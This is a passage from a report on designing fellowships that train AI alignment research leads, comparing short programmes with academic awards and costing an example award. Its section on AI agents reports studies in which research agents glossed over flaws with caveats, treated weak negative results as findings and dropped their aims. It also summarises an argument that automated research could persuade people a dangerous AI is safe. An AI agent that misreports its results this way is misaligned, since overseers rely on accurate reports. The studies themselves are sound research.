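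### How they compare with academic awards

The table uses an Emmy Noether group as the example of a junior group leader post.

| Award | Length | Money for staff | Who sets the direction | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, then 6–12 months for those who get an extension | None listed | Fellow and mentor, within the mentor's agenda | Find a job or grant, or found an organisation |
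| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months, with a possible extension | None listed | Mentors propose projects; fellows choose and shape them | Possible job offer |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | None listed | Fellow and mentor, with priority areas from OpenAI | None announced |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks (15 in the newer call), then up to 6 months | None listed | Fellow and mentor | Find a job or grant, or found an organisation |
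| Future of Life Institute postdoc | Up to 3 years | $10,000 for all research costs | Fellow, with a mentor's support | Find a job |
| NIH K99/R00 | Up to 2 supervised years, then up to 3 independent ones | Up to $249,000 a year in the second phase, which also covers salary and overheads | Fellow and supervisor, then the fellow alone | The second phase requires a tenure-track or equivalent post |
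| ERC Starting Grant | Up to 5 years | Much of the €1.5 million | The grantee | Find a permanent post, if the grantee has none |
| Emmy Noether group | 6 years, with a review after 3 | Included | The group leader | Find a professorship |

The four short programmes mainly train people to do research under supervision. Fellows can learn to plan a project, run it and write it up, and they make many of the daily decisions themselves when their mentor is available for only an hour or two a week. An extension adds practice in working alone. But fellows don't have to decide what several people should work on for years or deal with an employee whose project is failing, both of which an Emmy Noether leader might have to do.

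A MATS fellow who wants to direct a junior colleague during the extension has little time to do it. If recruiting one takes three months, a six-month extension leaves three months to work together, and a year-long one leaves nine. An ERC grantee who spends the same three months recruiting still has more than four and a half years.

The comparison is a little unfair because these programmes mostly recruit people earlier in their careers than the Emmy Noether Programme does. Their fellows are often closer to doctoral students than to new group leaders. Pivotal has taken first-year undergraduates as well as people with doctorates, and neither MATS nor Anthropic requires experience in machine learning.

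The organisers also describe their aims mostly as bringing people into the field. When Anthropic launched its programme, it said it wanted to support people in their "first forays into safety research", particularly mid-career technical professionals changing fields. Pivotal wants more talented people working on making AI go well, and OpenAI wants to develop "the next generation of talent". A fellow who joins someone else's team meets these aims.

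MATS is more ambitious. Its older overview said its main goal was to help people develop as AI safety researchers. MATS now says it trains "researchers and founders", and it has a track for people who want to start new AI safety projects. The track may attract future leaders, but founding an organisation is a hard way to get a first team, because the founder has to raise money and set up payroll as well as direct research.

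Two smaller opportunities come closer to leadership training. PIBBSS, which runs programmes for researchers from other fields, held a six-week residency on mathematical approaches to alignment in early 2026. It wanted residents to go on to win philanthropic funding for new research groups or other projects. The residency was even shorter than the other programmes, so residents would have to do most of their leading afterwards.

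GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, offers a job rather than an award. GovAI's *Research Fellow* describes a post in which fellows supervise junior researchers and have substantial freedom to choose projects and shape research agendas, with guidance from someone more senior. These are the two halves of a research lead's work, but the post is in governance rather than technical alignment.

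The short programmes may give more leadership training to their mentors than to their fellows. A MATS mentor picks people, gives them a research agenda and supervises them without having to raise money for their salaries. MATS has had more than 100 mentors, including Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. Many were already senior, but for a researcher who has finished a fellowship and can't yet afford staff, mentoring the next cohort may be the cheapest way to practise directing a team.

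## Which features carry over to alignment, and which depend on universities

An alignment funder could design a longer award by borrowing features from the academic ones. But many of those features work partly because of things universities do, such as hiring new professors every year and admitting doctoral students. Without these, the same features may achieve much less.

Since evaluations measure whole awards, the case for each feature also rests on reasoning about how it works.

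### A second phase that starts with a job

The K99/R00 pays for the independent phase only if the fellow finds a tenure-track or equivalent post, so the university's hiring decision is a second check on the funder's choice. The evidence that this condition helps is weak, because nobody has compared the scheme with a similar one that doesn't require a job offer.

The condition makes sense in biomedicine because fellows know which job to look for and which grant comes next.

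Alignment has no equally established job or grant for aspiring research leads. They can look for a professorship, join a company or non-profit that wants to pursue the same agenda, or found an organisation. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a post by someone who had recently started Apollo Research, argues that existing organisations grow too slowly to absorb the available talent.

The closest thing to an R01 may be the Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, one of its backers, reports that the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The official call, *The Alignment Project*, lists typical grants of £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing resources. A grant near the top of that range could support a small team for a few years, but researchers can't plan a career around the fund unless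 they know it will keep running.

A funder could replace the job requirement with a list of rights that any host must grant the researcher, such as choosing the research questions, hiring staff and applying for other money. But a university's job offer is also evidence of the researcher's quality, because the university is risking its own money. A non-profit that gets a fully funded researcher risks little and might accept almost anyone. Making the host pay part of the cost would make its offer stronger evidence.

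### Several years of money, and what companies pay

Multi-year funding depends less on universities than any other feature. It requires a funder to commit the money and an employer for the fellow. It lets the fellow start work that won't produce results before the next application deadline. The best evidence that this helps is the study of Howard Hughes investigators, though they also received large budgets. The Future of Life Institute's three-year postdoc shows that alignment funders can make long commitments.

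Alignment fellowships are harder to make attractive than academic ones. Academic fellows mostly choose between academic jobs with similar pay, whereas an alignment researcher may be choosing between a fellowship and a job at an AI company. If the company offers $500,000 a year and the fellowship pays $150,000, the fellow would give up $1.05 million over three years, which is more than many fellowships cost in total.

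Even large non-profits don't try to match company pay. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, has $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution pays well above what non-profits and universities usually offer, but it won't match the equity that leading AI companies give their staff. A fellowship will therefore attract people who care a great deal about choosing their own questions, and people who have no company offer.

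Companies also have more computing power and better access to the newest models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says work requiring these is often difficult for independent researchers.

How much this matters depends on the topic. In the main experiments of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each attempt to fix a model took about half an hour of training on a single chip, which a small independent group could afford. But the researchers also ran an experiment on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which an outsider could do only with the company's help.

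An alignment fellowship therefore suits theory and experiments on small open models better than work on how companies train their largest models. Some fellows will leave for a company partway through. The Markey trust stopped paying Scholars who moved to industry. An alignment funder could do the same, but it should still count fellows who lead a team at a company as successes.

### Money for staff

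Funding for staff lets a fellow practise directing people. There is little evidence that this makes fellows better leaders, because the studies of Emmy Noether groups couldn't rule out that the programme selected people who would have done well anyway.

Doctoral students do much of this work in universities. Alignment organisations outside universities don't have them, but they can choose from many junior researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many of the field's junior fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and the people who finish one need somewhere to work. A fellow with money for two salaries should find candidates easily.

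New research leads in alignment may have more trouble managing their teams. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), based partly on a conversation with a director of MATS, calls research management a substantial bottleneck because it takes management experience, people skills and some knowledge of the research. A fellowship could pay for an experienced research manager to help several new leads at once. Resolution has a similar need, and MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)* lists a management playbook for researchers new to leading teams as a possible project there.

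Funding for staff is probably the most useful feature to copy, because people in the field say it lacks senior people who can supervise. If each new lead hires two juniors, ten awards create ten leads and 20 supervised jobs.

### Freedom from deliverables

Fellows who aren't required to produce papers can drop a failing idea or spend a year learning a new subject. The best evidence for this is again the Howard Hughes study, which didn't cover junior researchers.

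An academic fellowship of this kind doesn't judge its fellows' work, but other people in their discipline do, because fellows soon have to apply for jobs. Alignment researchers provide this judgement less reliably, because they disagree about which problems matter and what would count as progress. A fellow could spend three years on a mistaken approach without hearing a serious objection.

A doctorate is one way to combine freedom with criticism. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that a good doctoral adviser is more of a mentor than a boss, and that students become research leads partly by learning to disagree with their adviser. But a student who needs publications to get a job may avoid questions that academic reviewers don't value. An alignment award could instead require no particular output but ask fellows to defend their work to critics once a year, without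 the outcome affecting their funding.

### Recognition and selection in a small field

The study of citations to Howard Hughes investigators' papers suggests that recognition matters most when people can't easily judge the work themselves. University hiring committees often can't judge it easily.

Alignment organisations rely more on personal knowledge of candidates. MATS found that the employers and funders it interviewed trusted having worked with someone, or a strong endorsement from a respected colleague, more than credentials, interviews or publications. These employers would learn little from a new award. Universities and governments might learn more, since they have fewer contacts in the field.

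Some interviewees wanted programmes to give each fellow a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering independence, research taste and other skills. These evaluations would cost almost nothing, and they could give fellows much of the credibility that a famous name gives in academia, but only if mentors are willing to criticise. One interviewee dismissed ordinary academic references because, they said, every professor calls their students brilliant.

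The evidence for selection by senior peers is somewhat better. The highest-ranked applicants the Markey committee turned down later did well, which suggests that the committee could recognise strong researchers. But the committee could draw on a large profession, whereas in a small field the reviewers often know the applicants.

Suppose alignment has 100 senior researchers who could serve on a panel, and each applicant has worked closely with five of them. If the funder picks eight reviewers at random, about 35% of applicants will have a close colleague on the panel. In a field with 1,000 senior researchers, the figure would be about 4%.

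Excluding everyone who knows an applicant would remove the bias but also the best information. A funder could let former mentors and colleagues write evaluations but not vote. It could also bring in reviewers from mathematics or machine learning, although they may be poor judges of whether a project matters for alignment. A small group of senior researchers may also share blind spots and reject anyone who questions them, and neither measure fully solves this problem.

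### What AI agents change

Long awards work for universities because a professor's job changes slowly. In alignment, a five-year award that starts in 2027 ends in 2032, and a research lead's job may look very different by then. Some teams at AI companies told MATS that their way of working had completely changed within three years.

AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could make research leads more valuable by doing the work other than choosing questions at low cost. But agents could also soon choose questions well themselves, which would leave little time for training new leads to be useful. Three studies from 2026 are relevant to these possibilities.

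In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each question. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' initial ideas were close to those of the human researchers. They went wrong later, when they tested the ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as findings. When automated reviews pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent.

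The study was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Most of the work used Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

Chen and colleagues got a much more favourable result on a narrower task. They gave agents sets of tests for ten known problems, such as deception and flattering the user, and asked them to find training methods that improved a small model's scores. They also paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers tackled.

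The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. A second experiment is more relevant to research leads. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both sets did about equally well, so starting from a human idea had no visible benefit.

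But people had already chosen the problems and the tests. An experienced lead might contribute most by deciding that a problem matters before anyone has a test for it, and the experiment couldn't measure that.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 build benchmarks for AI research systems, with different amounts of human direction. A good benchmark has to be hard as well as valid, so lower scores from the models tested are better. The table shows how two models scored on a benchmark the agent chose itself and on one people asked for, which tests how well models judge replies to peer reviewers.

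| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1, which built the benchmark | Claude Opus 5, which took no part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.1 |
| Detailed design and selected sources | 43.5 | 65.9 |

The detailed direction made a large difference, but the evidence is limited because the agent worked without direction only once, on a different topic, and the people who gave detailed instructions also supplied source material. On another benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, Opus 5 still scored 84.4 after detailed direction. Li and colleagues expect the pattern to change as models improve.

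Together, the studies suggest that an initial idea is becoming the least valuable thing a research lead provides. A one-sentence aim helped little in Li and colleagues' study, and the human ideas in Chen and colleagues' study didn't help. People still seemed to help when they worked out in detail what to measure, or could tell that an approach had failed. These skills take longer to practise than coming up with a project. MATS's interviewees complained that three months is often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

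### Does training leads still pay?

Many of the organisations that MATS interviewed expect AI agents to make research leads more valuable. Most of the technical ones think that people who create new research approaches will be more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. They already find that senior engineers get more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept bad code. The forecasts about research leads are still predictions, and MATS hasn't formally checked how well its similar 2024 report held up.

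Cheap agents also let one lead direct more work. Chen and colleagues spent roughly $4 an hour on each agent, not counting the chips for training, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

Someone still has to catch the agents' mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive them. The answers to some alignment questions can't be reliably tested, and agents with the same training may all make the same error. Chen and colleagues' agents used the same basic approach in 98% of their methods for reducing flattery. But Bowkis and colleagues also expect human researchers to make undetected errors on questions without reliable tests, so training more research leads would reduce the danger only if those leads were good at finding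 such errors.

The opposite view is that agents will learn to do the lead's job too. Resolution, which is investing heavily in automating its own research, says artificial superintelligence may arrive within the next few years. If that happens, many people now starting a fellowship would lead a team only briefly.

Slower forecasts put this decades away. Alignment research may also be automated later than some other kinds of AI research. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but they warn that more serious problems may appear only when an AI works for days. Experiments on those problems would take longer.

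A short supervised phase is a good idea under either forecast, provided that the fellow can learn enough in a year. Suppose a fellow trains for two years before leading a team. The fellow can then lead for two years if agents can replace research leads in four years, or for 18 if they take 20. Cutting the training to one year adds a year of leadership in both cases, which is 50% more under the fast forecast and about 6% more under the slow one.

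The fast forecast is also a reason to favour people who could lead a team now if they had the money. They might need staff more than training, like the Markey Scholars who were already independent when they won.

AI agents could also make it harder to become a lead without a fellowship. MATS's interviewees expect less demand for junior technical work within two to five years. If junior researchers have learned judgement by running other people's experiments, the field may have to fund that practice directly.

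### What one more research lead costs

A funder that wants more research leads should care about how much an award changes someone's chances of becoming one, rather than how good those chances already are. For example, a hypothetical funder makes 20 awards of $1 million each and can choose between two groups of applicants.

| | Good alternatives | Few alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of becoming a lead without the award | 60% | 20% |
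| Chance with the award | 75% | 50% |
| Leads among 20 fellows | 15 | 10 |
| Would have become leads anyway | 12 | 4 |
| Additional leads | 3 | 6 |
| Cost per additional lead | $6.7 million | $3.3 million |

The funder gets twice as many additional leads by choosing applicants with few alternatives, but only half of these fellows become leads, compared with three-quarters of the others. A donor who looks only at the success rate would prefer the programme that produces fewer additional leads, so the funder has to explain in advance why it expects a lower success rate.

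The calculation treats all leads as equally valuable. If each lead from the group with good alternatives did more than twice as much for the field, that group would be the better one to fund. The ERC study found possible gains only among the highest-ranked winners, so a funder shouldn't assume that weaker applicants always benefit more. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from people becoming leads sooner than they otherwise would have.

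The assumed effects are optimistic too. The NIH's F32 fellowship, a much cheaper award, seems to raise a recipient's chance of winning an R01 by only a few percentage points. If a $1 million alignment award raised a recipient's chance of becoming a research lead by four points, each additional lead would cost $25 million.

The alternatives that matter are other ways to lead research, and even a strong researcher may have few of them. A talented engineer may have several company offers, none of which includes choosing an agenda. Someone else may work on a question that no funder has asked about, or live far from the field's main offices. Applicants have an incentive to exaggerate how much they need the award, so a funder should look at their actual offers and grants.

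An award that produces another research lead may also take that person away from another role. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, which draws on conversations with about 30 senior leaders, argues that the field needs more generalists. The post also announces a residency for generalists, so it isn't a neutral source. But if it is right, an award could do harm by persuading a good manager to run a research team instead of an organisation.

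### Proposals so far

*Alignment Fellowship*, a forum post by a potential donor, proposes paying about three people for two years each to work on whatever they like. The potential donor believes that applying for grants and constantly justifying their work makes researchers less productive. Members of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, would nominate candidates and either vote or delegate their vote to someone else.

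Most people who replied liked the idea of free money for good researchers but not the vote. They objected that it would become a popularity contest, with candidates spending time promoting themselves and learning to game the system if it runs again. Being a good researcher also doesn't make someone a good judge of other researchers.

They suggested several alternatives:

- About ten people with different views would each nominate candidates in secret, and the donor would choose among them.
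- Researchers would rate one another's judgement, and ratings from people whom others trust would count for more.
- A prediction market would estimate which proposals a respected but busy researcher would approve, and the donor would fund the top ones.

One reply to the market idea was that it would reproduce the respected researcher's blind spots. When discussing the secret nominations, the proposer said they weren't qualified to make the final choice themselves. Any selection system in alignment has to rely on someone's judgement, and the field has few people whose judgement most others accept.

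People also disagreed about how much to pay fellows. The proposer mentioned $200,000, the sum the Thiel Fellowship had paid young people to pursue their own projects. One person thought about $75,000 a year would provide most of the benefit, and that even $20,000 to $25,000 a year could give many people a useful safety net. Smaller awards reach more people but can't pay for staff. The proposal is closer to a junior fellow society than to an Emmy Noether group, and its fellows would still need to find a team afterwards.

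Alignment researchers have also discussed an organisation that works like a university department. It would employ leads with different agendas, give them offices and help them raise money for their teams. This would give fellows a job to move on to, which alignment lacks. Sceptics reply that it is hard to judge a new researcher without judging their agenda, so an organisation open to every agenda might struggle to keep its standards high. The organisation could appoint a few senior people in different areas and let each choose the leads in their own area, though this would still leave out a researcher whose idea fits none of those areas.

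### An illustrative two-phase award

The following design is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It would cost $1 million per fellow over three years.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 year | 2 years |
| Fellow's salary and employment costs | $150,000 | $150,000 a year |
| Two junior researchers | None | $180,000 a year |
| Computing and other costs | $50,000 | $70,000 a year |
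| Total | $200,000 | $800,000 |

In the first year, the fellow would develop an agenda with advice from someone other than their former mentor. They would also supervise one participant in a short programme such as MATS, to practise directing someone before hiring.

The second phase would start once a host signed an agreement letting the fellow choose the questions, hire the two researchers, publish the results and take the remaining money elsewhere. The host would pay for office space and administration, so that accepting a fellow cost it money. If no host signed within 18 months, the funder would keep the $800,000 for someone else.

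The funder would favour good applicants with no other clear route to leading a team. People who had worked with an applicant would write a structured evaluation but not vote. The fellow would have a yearly discussion with critics but would not have to produce any particular output.

The design's weakest assumption is that someone will pay for the group after the third year. A tenure-track post normally outlasts the R00, but here the fellow's job and both junior jobs could end when the award does. The award would then have produced a research lead for two years. Before launching the award, a funder could ask likely hosts and other donors what they would need to see from a group in its second year to support it for a fourth.
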